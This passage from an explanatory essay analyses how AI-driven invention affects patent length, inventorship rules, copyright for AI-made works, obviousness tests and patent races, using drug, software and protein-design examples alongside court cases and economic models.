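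Secrecy could replace patents for some of these sales, but it makes them harder because a manufacturer can't search for an invention it has never heard of. The seller also has to reveal the idea before anyone will pay for it, and the buyer may then use it without paying. Secrecy stops protecting a drug as soon as a competitor can analyze the pill. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that refusing patents on AI discoveries could make investors less willing to fund physical testing, and that well-funded companies might hide their findings.

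De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman also worry that nobody would pay to build invention machines if the machines' inventions earned nothing. This worry is less pressing by 2026 because AI developers charge customers for general-purpose models, whatever they use them for. A drug company would pay less for such a model if it couldn't protect what the model found, but drug discovery is only one of many uses. The three conclude in their 2023 paper that AI-generated inventions should be patentable, but they call this an "uneasy case".

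### How much research responds to longer protection

Developers need some protection, and the right amount depends on how much more research firms do when a patent lasts a year longer. Economists have tried to measure this using surveys, changes in the law and differences between diseases.

In the 1980s, Edwin Mansfield asked American manufacturers what share of their inventions they would not have developed without patents. Drug makers said about 60%, and electrical equipment makers said about 11%. Budish and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to give drugs longer patents than electrical equipment. But firms that own patents have an interest in calling them essential. Mansfield also asked about the effect of having no patents, not shorter ones, so a firm that couldn't do without a patent might do just as well with 15 years as with 20. His survey came before software patents were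 common.

Researchers can study how firms respond to changes in patent law instead of relying on what firms say. Sakakibara and Branstetter looked at Japanese companies after reforms in 1988 strengthened their patents, and found no sign that the companies did more research. Qian studied new drug patent laws in 26 countries between 1978 and 2002, and Lerner examined major changes in patent policy in 60 countries over 150 years. Neither found a measurable increase in research by domestic firms.

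Budish and colleagues explain why these results don't show that governments could shorten patents without losing much invention. Countries often strengthened their patents as part of trade deals that also exposed local firms to foreign competition. The studies followed domestic firms, while a longer patent in one country also rewards foreign companies that sell there. Most important, companies invent for a world market. If a country with 2% of world sales extends its patents from 17 years to 20, an inventor's total protected sales rise by only about 0.35%. Even a strong response to that increase would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in research budgets. Another difficulty is that the Japanese reforms mainly let a single patent cover more claims, so they changed the breadth of patents more than their length.

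By contrast, David Abrams found a very large response. Under a trade agreement that took effect in the mid-1990s, the United States changed how it calculated the patent term, and some kinds of inventions gained more time than others. An extra 114 days was associated with 21% more patent applications, equivalent to 66% more for a full year, which is hard to believe. Abrams acknowledged that much or all of the jump could come from applicants rushing or delaying filings around the date of the change. Budish and colleagues add that a longer patent makes it worthwhile to file on research that a firm has already done. Bertolotti found that, in fields likely to lose protection, research sped up ahead of the 1995 change, which also suggests that this episode is a poor guide to lasting behavior.

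The cancer-trial study by Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) avoids some of these problems. A cancer drug usually has to be shown to extend patients' lives. Trials can show this quickly in patients with advanced cancer and a short life expectancy, but may take many years in patients with early cancer. Because the patent term is already running during the trial, a drug with a shorter trial reaches the market with more of its patent left. The law therefore unintentionally gives these drugs different amounts of protection, in a market large enough to influence companies everywhere.

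Companies invested more where trials were shorter. If the extra time under patent was the only reason, the results imply 7–24% more research for each additional year. Budish and colleagues call that assumption "very strong". Shorter trials also cost less and bring in money sooner, which would appeal to investors even without patents.

This estimate is still the most useful one here because it measures spending on clinical trials, which drugs still need even when ideas are easy to produce. It also leaves a lot of room for error. In the earlier illustration of a 20-year patent on inventions that stay useful for 40 years, an extra year was worthwhile if it brought 1% more inventions. If inventions increase in proportion to research, an extra year would meet that standard even if patents accounted for only a seventh of the lowest estimate. On this evidence, cutting protection for drugs looks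 risky. The evidence has very little bearing on software or electronics, for which nobody has a comparable estimate.

All of these studies also date from when people did the inventing. None separates spending on finding ideas from spending on developing them, so they cannot show how firms would respond once finding ideas became cheap.

### Where the bottleneck was in 2026

Protein design shows how much AI has changed which part of drug research is expensive. Many modern medicines are proteins that attach to a particular target in the body and block it. In November 2026, the AI developer OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could design new proteins of this kind. Its paper *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence that designed proteins bound to all five targets in one experiment.

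In that experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structure of each target and marked where the new protein should attach. The model wrote programs that designed the protein's shape. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequence and helped choose candidates, and a partner company, Onava, made and tested them. 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, a news report from Taiwan, reports that 35 of 322 proteins, or 10.9%, showed binding. Of these, 18 were for one target and only one was for another. Changing the sequence of an existing protein was easier than designing a new shape. For one target, 75 of 88 redesigned proteins showed binding.

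At a hit rate of about 11%, finding one protein that binds means making about nine on average, which is cheap by the standards of drug development. The tests did not show whether the proteins avoid binding to other molecules, stay stable, have the intended biological effect, or are safe and effective as treatments. Answering those questions accounts for most of the cost of developing a drug, and nearly all of that work remains to be done for GPT-6.2's designs.

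Testing may already cost more than design, even in the laboratory. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) describes a similar project by Anthropic, whose model Claude ran existing specialist programs and produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets. The work took 12,500 hours of computing on H100 chips, a common type of AI processor, and Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost over $100,000. At, say, $3 an hour, the chips would have cost $37,500, not counting the charge for Claude. A clinical trial would cost many times as much as either the computing or the laboratory tests.

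A bottleneck similar to clinical trials has appeared in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. With all the AI tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes to a program), worked on 50% more projects, and released only 30% more finished versions.

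| What developers produced | Output with AI tools, compared with output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model, which gives the two equal weight and sets both to 1 at the start, is

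*output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>*

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If AI doubles the amount of code and people work no more than before, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, output rises by only 26%.

The gap between 180% and 30% is somewhat misleading. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software themselves. The comparable increase in commits, excluding those agents, is 140%. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may ship weeks or months later, and that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025. Some of the gap may therefore close with time. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal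 use.

Demirer and colleagues also found that releases of new apps in four large app stores increased from 2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. A growing share of the new apps had almost no users. The researchers couldn't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users just hadn't found them yet.

Software may need more than minimal protection even when code is cheap to write. Writing code is part of development, so AI is already cutting some development costs. But developers still have to spend money finding out which products people want, and copiers avoid that cost by waiting to see which ones succeed. Suppose the software in the first example finds an audience only one time in five. Revenue from the one success must then cover the four failures as well, so the break-even term rises from 1.9 years to 9.5, which is longer than the drug's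 8.2. A developer may recover some of the added cost by being first or by building a base of loyal users, but cheap code alone doesn't establish that a two-year right is enough.

### If AI makes development cheaper too

AI could reduce the cost of developing drugs without making any trial cheaper. Suppose the drug company spends its 400 on ten candidates at 40 each, and only one works. If better designs raised the success rate to one in five, the company would need only five candidates and would spend 200. AI might also find suitable patients faster, handle paperwork or spot a failing drug earlier. The wait for results is harder to shorten, because a trial that must prove patients live longer has to run long enough to show it, unless regulators accept an earlier sign that the drug works.

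The table continues the drug and software example. It assumes that development originally takes ten years for the drug and one year for the software, and that the patent runs from the start of development.

| What AI reduces | Drug: years of protected sales needed | Drug: patent length needed | Software: years of protected sales needed | Software: patent length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20 | 10 | 11 |
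| Invention cost by 90% | 8.2 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Also development cost by half | 4.2 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Also development time by half | 4.2 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| All costs and development time by 90% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |

When AI cuts only the cost of invention, as is roughly true in 2026, the software and the drug need very different patents, and any single term is either much too long for the software or too short for the drug. If development also becomes cheaper and faster, the drug's needs come closer to the software's, so the case for treating drugs as an exception holds only while testing them remains expensive.

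Faster development would also make existing patents more generous without any change in the law. With a 20-year term, halving the drug's development time gives its owner 15 years of protected sales instead of ten, while cheaper trials reduce the required number to 4.2. To keep the reward constant, a government would have to shorten the term as trials got faster, or start it when the product goes on sale.

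As in the open-ended pool, however, lower costs would also make new projects viable, such as treatments for diseases with few patients. A drug that costs 2,000 to develop and earns 50 a year needs 40 years of protected sales, so no company would attempt it under a 20-year patent. If AI cut that cost to 500, the drug would need ten years of protected sales plus the time spent on trials. If the same cost cut applied to today's drugs, a patent term just long enough for them would be too short for this one.

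## What protection AI-made inventions and works get now

In the United States and most other countries, an invention such as the drug or software in the last example can get full patent protection if a person conceived it and none if a machine did. Copyright law draws a similar line between works in which a person made the expressive choices and works in which a machine made them. Neither rule depends on what the invention or work cost to create or develop.

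Lawmakers wrote both rules when every inventor and author was human, so the rules had little effect on incentives. Now the rules can determine whether a company earns 20 years of monopoly profits.

### Inventors must be human

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the patent rule with DABUS, an AI system that he says invented a food container and a flashing emergency light on its own. He applied for patents around the world with DABUS as the inventor. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, by Singh, Sareen and Joshi, describes the results as "a wall of rejections". South Africa, which registers patents without examining the invention, was an exception.

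In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all American patent appeals, held that only people can be inventors. The court based its ruling on the Patent Act, which defines an inventor as an "individual", rather than on the Constitution, so Congress could change the rule. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

The Federal Circuit did not decide when a person can patent something invented with AI's help. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, issued to its examiners in November 2025, treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. A person who works alone with AI is the inventor if they conceived the invention. Conception means having a specific solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan". The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry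 it out without extensive research.

The USPTO's February 2024 guidance used a test that courts developed for teams of human inventors, which requires each person to have made a significant contribution. The USPTO now uses that test only to settle credit among people. Rich and Borella (2025) call the revision a change of emphasis because both versions rest on the same court decisions. The USPTO revised the guidance because it wants its examiners to be more willing to grant patents.

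Examiners must reject an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. If an application lists only people, examiners presume that those people are the inventors. In practice, applicants decide whether a person conceived the invention, and nobody is likely to check unless the patent is disputed.

A 2025 antibiotic project shows how hard that decision can be. Aarti Krishnan and colleagues used AI models to generate nearly 30 million candidate molecules, 22 of which went on to laboratory testing. One worked well against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections. The researchers had set the goal and the criteria, but they didn't know the molecule's structure until the AI produced it. A court might decide that they had only a research plan.

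They could also reasonably argue that they were the inventors. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had conceived of the active compound before a researcher identified it among several candidates, and the USPTO's appeal board held that the researcher was its inventor. If the law treats AI as incapable of conceiving anything, the first person to recognize the useful molecule might qualify in the same way.

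The USPTO's guidance does not bind the courts. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on advice from the American law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that judges had not taken a position on it by November 2026.

### Authors must make the expressive choices

Thaler also tried to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by another of his AI systems, but the US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That leaves the human-author rule in place, but the Supreme Court did not endorse it. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), the justices could still take up the question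 in a later case.

Thaler's application was easy to refuse because he listed the machine as the only author. Most people who use AI make some choices of their own. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that, with the AI tools then available, prompts alone did not give a user enough control over the output to count as its author. A person can still own the copyright in their own text or drawing if it remains recognizable in the output, and in their creative editing or arrangement of what the AI produced. The Office saw no need for a new right to cover the rest.

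Jason Allen is challenging that position in court. He won first place at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made in the image generator Midjourney. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he argues that refining the picture through more than 600 prompts was creative work and that Midjourney is a tool like a camera. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers asked the court to rule for the agency without a trial. The case was still pending in late May, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) was published.

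Chinese courts have given prompts more weight than the US Copyright Office has. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized a user's copyright in a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the choice of prompts and settings reflected the user's own judgment. A court in Changshu later protected a Midjourney picture whose creator had revised the prompts and edited the result. Both courts still required human creativity, but they found it partly in prompts that the US office would probably consider insufficient.

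British law has protected some works with no human author since 1988. It treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on abolishing this protection and said it would prefer to abolish it unless there was evidence that it was useful.

### Naming a person, keeping records or keeping quiet

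When a company applies for a patent on a valuable invention made by its AI, it can name an employee as the inventor at almost no cost. German law openly allows something close to this. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an application in which Thaler named himself as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

In the United States the danger comes later, when the company sues a competitor for copying and has to hand over its records. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* raises the possibility that they will show that AI conceived the whole invention. The company could not then correct the patent, because there would be no human inventor to name.

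Lawyers therefore advise companies to record what people contributed, but they disagree about what counts as good evidence. Nixon Peabody suggests keeping prompts that are specific enough to show that the AI only carried out a person's instructions. Its example is a prompt that supplies genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and asks for genes that meet stated conditions. A request for possible treatments based on all cancer data would be too general, so a person would need to do creative selection or testing afterwards.

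IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) puts much less weight on prompts, since even a precise prompt may describe only the problem. It recommends a dated statement in which the inventor describes the solution and what the AI did. If the inventor's contribution was to choose among the AI's suggestions, the company should also keep the rejected suggestions and the reasons for rejecting them. This advice fits the USPTO's definition of conception better, because a person who asks for genes that meet certain conditions doesn't yet know which genes they are.

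A company that suspects its AI did the inventing, however, may be safer in court if it keeps few records. Courts presume that a patent is valid, and a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to overturn it. IPWatchdog observes that records too thin to show who conceived an invention also cannot prove that the named inventor did not conceive it.

That presumption is less help to a company that wants to license or sell the patent, because the buyer will ask who invented what. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that buyers should treat uncertainty about inventorship as a separate risk and include it in the price.

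The company's other main option is to keep the invention secret. Suppose it could patent an AI-made version of the water filter but sees a one-in-four chance that a court would void the patent at the start. The patent would provide an average of 15 years of protection instead of 20, so secrecy is better only if the secret would last more than 15 years. This is unlikely for a filter that rivals can buy and take apart. It is more plausible for a manufacturing process that never leaves the factory, although a rival using a similar AI system might soon find the same process. Nixon Peabody warns that entering a secret into a public AI tool may weaken its legal protection.

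A short-lived secret may still make an invention worthwhile. If rivals needed two years to copy the filter, the $380,000 version in the earlier example would have time to break even, but the $1.82 million version would not. Refusing patents would therefore stop only the more expensive version, but the public would also learn less about how the cheaper one works.

### Whether one claim can void a whole patent

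A patent ends with a list of claims, numbered statements that define what it covers. The law firm Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor could be a "poison pill" that invalidates the whole patent, including the claims that people did conceive. It bases this warning on an April 2026 Federal Circuit decision about railings.

Fortress Iron, an American company, designed a railing panel with vertical cables, but the cables twisted when tightened. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, suggested changes that went into the final design. Fortress left both off its patents. During a lawsuit against a competitor, it conceded that they were coinventors. It found Lin and added him to the patents, but it couldn't find Huang, who had left his job in 2016.

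US law lets a court correct a patent's list of inventors only after everyone concerned has had notice and a chance to be heard. In *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, Judge Lourie (2026) held that this included Huang, whom Fortress couldn't notify. Fortress therefore couldn't correct the two patents, and the court ruled both invalid. Fortress Iron (2026) petitioned for a rehearing the following month. IPWatchdog was still treating the decision as good law in September.

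The case involved no AI, and the court did not discuss individual claims. The warning comes from combining the decision with an older rule. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* cites *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), under which contributing to one claim can be enough to make someone a joint inventor of the patent. The argument is that if AI conceived one claim, the patent omits an inventor, and because an AI system cannot be added as an inventor, the whole patent is invalid, as Fortress's patents were.

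Under *Thaler v. Vidal*, only a person can be an inventor, so a patent that names every person who contributed isn't missing an inventor, even if AI also contributed. A claim that AI conceived might still be invalid because no person conceived it. But American courts normally judge each claim's validity separately, so the other claims could survive. The risk to the whole patent is much greater if AI conceived every claim, because the people named on the patent would then have invented nothing in it.

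### Which inventions the rule discourages

The economic case for refusing to protect AI-made inventions is that it prevents windfalls, such as the one on the software in the earlier example, without requiring the government to estimate what each invention cost.

But a blanket refusal would also apply to the drug, which still needs 8.2 years of protected sales. The United States separately stops copiers from relying on a drug's trial data, usually for five years if it is a new chemical drug. Five years would be too short, so the drug might never reach patients.

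Concealing AI's role makes the problem worse. Suppose AI invented both products, each company names an employee as the inventor, and courts void some of these patents before the product earns anything. The table shows how many years of protected sales each company can expect on average.

| Chance that a court voids the patent | Drug (needs 8.2 years) | Software (needs 1.9 years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 19 |
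| 10% | 9 | 17.1 |
| 20% | 8 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 5 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.9 |

The drug stops being worth developing once the risk of invalidity passes 18%, while the software is still profitable at almost 90%. A moderate risk can deter the company that needs a patent while leaving the other company most of its windfall. The numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern should hold whenever one product has a much thinner margin than another. The effect may be stronger in practice, because makers of generic drugs have good reason to challenge the patents on successful medicines.

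The loss of information that de Rassenfosse and colleagues warned about also matters for deciding how long patents should last. If applicants hide what the AI did, nobody can use patent records to find out which industries now get their ideas cheaply. Examiners also lose evidence that could help them decide whether an invention was obvious.

### Proposals to change who can be an inventor

The law professor Ryan Abbott, who led the legal campaign for the DABUS applications, wants patents to list an AI system as the inventor when it did the inventing. The system's owner would own the patent. A patent can't motivate an AI system, but Abbott argues that it can motivate the people who build and use the system. Naming the AI system would also stop people from taking credit for work they didn't do.

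A 2026 proposal would let any legal or equitable owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor. Congress would replace "individual" in the definition of an inventor with "inventive entity" and repeal the requirement that inventors sign an oath. A patent would no longer depend on a complete list of contributors, so a case like *Fortress Iron* could not arise. Companies would have less reason to keep inventions secret, and the public would still get a description of each patented invention.

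The Constitution authorizes Congress to give exclusive rights to "inventors". Opponents of patents for inventions that no person conceived could argue that this means people, and courts haven't settled the point. Congress would also have to decide who owns such inventions. Under current US law, a patent right starts with the human inventor, who usually signs it over to an employer. Without a human inventor, the AI developer, the company using the system and the employee who wrote the prompt might all claim ownership.

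A narrower change would keep the human-inventor rule but bar courts from voiding a patent because AI conceived part of the invention. This would protect honest applicants from losing a patent over a mistake, but it would also make it safer for people who contributed nothing to exaggerate their part.

Keeping the present rule avoids these problems and requires no new law. It can work reasonably well while people still do enough of the inventing to meet the test. As AI does more of the inventing, the USPTO will either grant more patents that might not survive a challenge or accept smaller and smaller human contributions.

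Letting an AI's owner file for patents and letting the AI be named as inventor would remove much of the reason to hide AI's role. But these changes would also give AI-made inventions the full 20-year patent term, even when two years of protection would be enough. A shorter term for AI-made inventions would bring back the reason to lie about who invented them. Lawmakers could avoid that by linking the term to development costs instead, since it is much easier to check what a company spent on clinical trials than who first thought of the molecule.

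## The obviousness test, races to be first and the volume of patents

Under the obviousness test, patent offices already refuse to patent an invention that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, whoever or whatever invented it. If AI makes many inventions easy to find, a strict version of this test could prevent windfalls from them without shortening the patent term for other inventions.

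### How examiners judge obviousness

American examiners follow steps that the Supreme Court set out in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). Suppose a company claims a water filter with a self-cleaning valve. The examiner gathers the prior art, meaning everything relevant that was public before the company filed, and decides how much skill an ordinary filter engineer has. The examiner then lists the differences between the new filter and the old ones. If coffee machines already use the valve, the examiner asks whether that engineer would have had a reason to put one in a filter and would have expected it to work. The company's case is stronger if others had tried and failed to solve the problem, and weaker if several people came up with the same filter at about the same time.

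European examiners start from the closest earlier product and work out what problem the invention's differences from it solve. They then ask whether a skilled person would have solved that problem the same way, as Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues explain in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*.

The skilled person is imaginary, and American courts assume this person has ordinary creativity but complete knowledge of the prior art, down to a single copy of a doctoral thesis in a foreign library. The more skill a court assumes, the more inventions it will find obvious, and the parties to a lawsuit often disagree about the right level. *Everything Is Obvious* (Abbott, 2019) describes a case about oil-refining catalysts in which Mobil, defending its patents, said the skilled person had a bachelor's degree. Its opponent, Amoco, said a doctorate, and the court settled on a master's.

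### How much sooner a patent brings an invention

In *Graham*, the Supreme Court also gave an economic reason for the test, as a way to weed out inventions that people would have devised and disclosed without the prospect of a patent. Courts have mostly ignored this reason because it seemed too hard to apply. In *The Inducement Standard of Patentability*, Abramowicz and Duffy (2011) tried to make it workable by considering timing. Almost any invention would eventually be made without a patent, and the prospect of a patent speeds up almost any invention by a day or two, so they argue that an invention deserves a patent only if it would otherwise have arrived substantially later.

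How much later depends on how long the patent lasts. Suppose an invention would have arrived *Δ* years later without patents, free for anyone to copy, and the law instead gives it a patent of *t* years, where *t* is longer than *Δ*. As before, *v* is its yearly value at competitive prices and *D* is the yearly deadweight loss. For the first *Δ* years, the public has something it would otherwise have lacked, and gains *v − D* a year. For the other *t − Δ* years it would have had the invention anyway, so the patent only adds deadweight loss. The total is

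*Δ(v − D) − (t − Δ)D = Δv − tD*

The patent does more good than harm only if its length, *t*, is less than *Δv/D*, where *Δ* is the speed-up. If *v* is 1 and *D* is 0.25, the limit is four times the speed-up. A 20-year patent therefore has to bring the invention forward by more than five years, and a speed-up of three months justifies only a patent shorter than one year. These limits are generous because the formula ignores research costs, and inventing something earlier usually costs more.

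Abramowicz and Duffy also modelled how large the speed-up would likely be. In their model, the cost of an invention falls over time while its market grows, and competition ensures that somebody invents it as soon as the profit covers the cost. With their numbers, a 20-year patent is worth about eight times as much as the two-year head start an inventor would have without one. Companies hoping for a patent can therefore afford to invent when the cost, relative to the market, is about eight times as high as they could afford without one. The speed-up is the time it takes for the cost, relative to the market, to fall by that factor.

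| Yearly fall in the cost of the invention | Speed-up from a 20-year patent | Net gain to society, in years of the invention's full value |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 50 years | 45 |
| 6% | About 20 years | 15 |
| 20% | About 8 years | 3 |
| 95% | A few months | A loss of more than 4 |

The last column applies the formula above, which also holds when the speed-up is longer than the patent.

Duffy's *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* adds that a very short patent term can be lengthened without harming the public, because companies invent so much sooner that the patent also expires sooner. Beyond some minimum length, extra years delay the expiry and the usual trade-off begins. Using the numbers behind the table, that minimum is about nine years if costs fall by 6% a year, but only about four months if they fall by 95% a year.

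No cost can keep falling by 95% a year for long, so the level it settles at is what matters. A two-year head start, worth $500,000, would more than pay for the $380,000 version of the water filter, so someone would make it almost at once, with or without a patent. If AI cut the cost of a more ambitious filter from $10 million to $1 million, a patent could still bring it forward by years. Shortening all patent terms would remove the windfall on the first filter but might prevent the second from being made. A good obviousness test would refuse a patent on the first and still grant one on the second.

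### When several inventors arrive together

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day (IPWatchdog, *How Patent Races Impact Innovation*, 2020). Thompson and Kuhn found that such races are common, particularly in information technology (*Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, 2017).

Even if the runner-up is only days behind, the prospect of a patent may have brought the invention forward by more than those few days, because both inventors may have started only in the hope of getting one. The progress of rivals who weren't seeking a patent is better evidence of when the invention would have arrived without one.

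Nobody can patent a theorem, so two proofs released on November 23, 2026 are a case of this kind. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP and that OpenAI released another later the same day. VP ≠ VNP is the statement that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers, at least using only addition and multiplication. The mathematician Leslie Valiant had asked in 1979 whether a fast method exists. Nobody had found one, even though the permanent differs from the better-known determinant only in some plus and minus signs.

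新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, after the problem had been open for 47 years. According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), the proofs share some ideas but differ in key steps. They also reach different results about how many operations are needed to compute the permanent, and Anthropic's result is slightly stronger. Anthropic's publication may have prompted OpenAI's, so the companies may have finished days or weeks apart. Even a gap of a month would justify only a four-month patent on a comparable invention, if both companies would have pursued it anyway.

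The gap between the first and second companies to find an invention gets shorter when more companies search and when each search takes less time. Suppose each company needs five years on average to find an invention, and its chance of success is the same every day. The average gap is then five years with two companies and six months with eleven. If AI also cuts the average search to six months, the gap with eleven companies falls to about 18 days. Companies using similar models may find the invention even closer together, because the same improvement in the models brings the problem within reach of all of them.

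Courts have to be careful with the history of a problem for the same reason. In 1983 Judge Richard Posner held that a wrench with a quick-release button was obvious because someone would soon have made it without a patent. Abramowicz and Duffy point out that a 1928 patent had the same essential elements, and that nobody took the remaining step for 35 years. The full court overturned the decision. Decades of failure were good evidence that the wrench was hard to invent. Decades of failure to prove VP ≠ VNP were also good evidence that it was hard to prove in 2020, but they were weak evidence of how hard it would be for the models of November 2026.

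### How races waste resources

A race to patent first can waste most of the money AI saves. Suppose a patent will earn its owner 10, each attempt costs 1, and every company that tries will succeed at about the same time, with chance deciding who files first. Up to ten companies can join before the average one loses money. If ten join, together they spend 10 on an invention that one could have made for 1. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to 0.1, a hundred companies can join, and together they still spend 10.

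Patent races can lead to too much research or too little. IPdigIT's *Patent races* (2014) traces the economics back to papers by Loury in 1979 and by Lee and Wilde in 1980, and describes two opposing forces. Inventors usually capture only part of an invention's value to society, which leads to too little research, but companies that join a race ignore the losses they cause their rivals, which leads to too much. When success is uncertain, extra companies make it more likely that somebody succeeds, so a disease with few promising leads may need several teams. Most of the extra attempts are wasted, however, when any good AI model would find the answer.

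The number of companies with good enough models may limit the waste from patent races. Letting the runner-up use its own invention would also limit it, by making winning worth less. Thompson and Kuhn found that winners do more follow-on research than losers, but that doesn't show that races increase the total amount of that research.

### If the skilled person uses AI

Abbott proposes that where researchers commonly use AI, courts should assume that the imaginary skilled person in the obviousness test does too. Once AI is the standard way of inventing in a field, the machine would become the skilled person, and an invention would be obvious if that machine could reproduce it easily enough. Inventors could still get patents through an unusual insight, a better machine or private data. But Abbott expects that as standard machines improve, everything may eventually become obvious, which would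 end patents in their present form.

Patent offices have been slow to address this question. According to Gierse and colleagues, the prevailing view in fall 2025 was that the European Patent Office's skilled person did not yet routinely use generative AI. In the United States, Manatt's *U.S. Patent Office Updates Guidance on Obviousness but Sidesteps Use of AI* says that the updated instructions to examiners left the question open.

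To apply Abbott's standard, a court would have to choose a model. Abbott imagines a field in which one system has 35% of the market and another has 20%. He would refuse a patent only if the invention were obvious to both, so that inventions from a system that outperforms its rival could still be patented. The chosen version would also have to predate the application, since a later version's training data might include a description of the invention. Gierse and colleagues note that anyone can download and archive open models for this purpose. But many of the strongest models are not available for download, so the archived models might be less capable than those engineers could use at the time.

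The court would then have to decide how long the model may run, because the same question can produce a different answer each time. If a model finds the invention in 1% of attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. Abbott suggests a limit such as one day. But somebody would still have to pick the right answer from hundreds of wrong ones, and that can cost much more than generating them, as it does for protein designs.

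The wording of the problem can also reveal the solution. European examiners define the problem only after seeing the invention, and noticing the problem may have been the hard part. Written Description (2018), a patent law blog, agrees that the test should change as computers make invention cheaper, but doubts that redefining the skilled person is the right way to change it. Few cases seem to depend on exactly how skilled that person is.

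It is also hard to distinguish an AI system that found an invention from one that could have. 张 reports that Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came from an internal research version of Claude. Suppose a model like that invented a battery additive that no model on the market could have found. Under Abbott's standard, the additive would be patentable even if competitors would have found it six months later, when they got an equally capable model. Inventing it six months sooner would justify a two-year patent at most, but the obviousness test allows only a full 20-year patent or none.

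Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, expects many patents to survive because AI can test endless combinations but can't have a sudden insight. That claim was doubtful by November 2026. According to 张, the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said the work on VP ≠ VNP went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Courts would also struggle to tell an insight from a long search. The Supreme Court once required a "flash of creative genius", and Congress abandoned that rule in 1952, partly because judges couldn't apply it consistently.

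Abbott's standard works worst for drugs, because a court would refuse a patent on any molecule that a good model could have suggested, however much the trials cost. Abbott acknowledges this and points to other support, such as the 12 years of market exclusivity the United States gives new biologic drugs.

Abramowicz and Duffy's approach handles drugs better because it measures how much sooner a patent brings a product to market, rather than how much sooner it produces the idea. If nobody would run the trials without a patent, the patent brings the drug to market much sooner, however quickly AI found the molecule. The approach also relies on evidence that an examiner or judge can check, such as a recent collapse in the cost of inventing or competitors who built the same product without seeking a patent. It requires more economic judgment than most examiners now exercise, but less guesswork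 than imagining what an old AI model would have found in a day.

### More applications, and publications meant to block them

Any version of the test works only if examiners have time to apply it. AI makes it cheaper both to find ideas and to write applications, and Perritt cites an American patent issued in September 2025 on an application that AI had largely drafted. Suppose a company would have to spend $12,000 to prepare and file an application that has one chance in a hundred of leading to a patent worth $1 million. The application is worth $10,000 on average, so the company doesn't file. If AI cuts the cost to $3,000, the company files, and it has the same reason to file on every similar idea.

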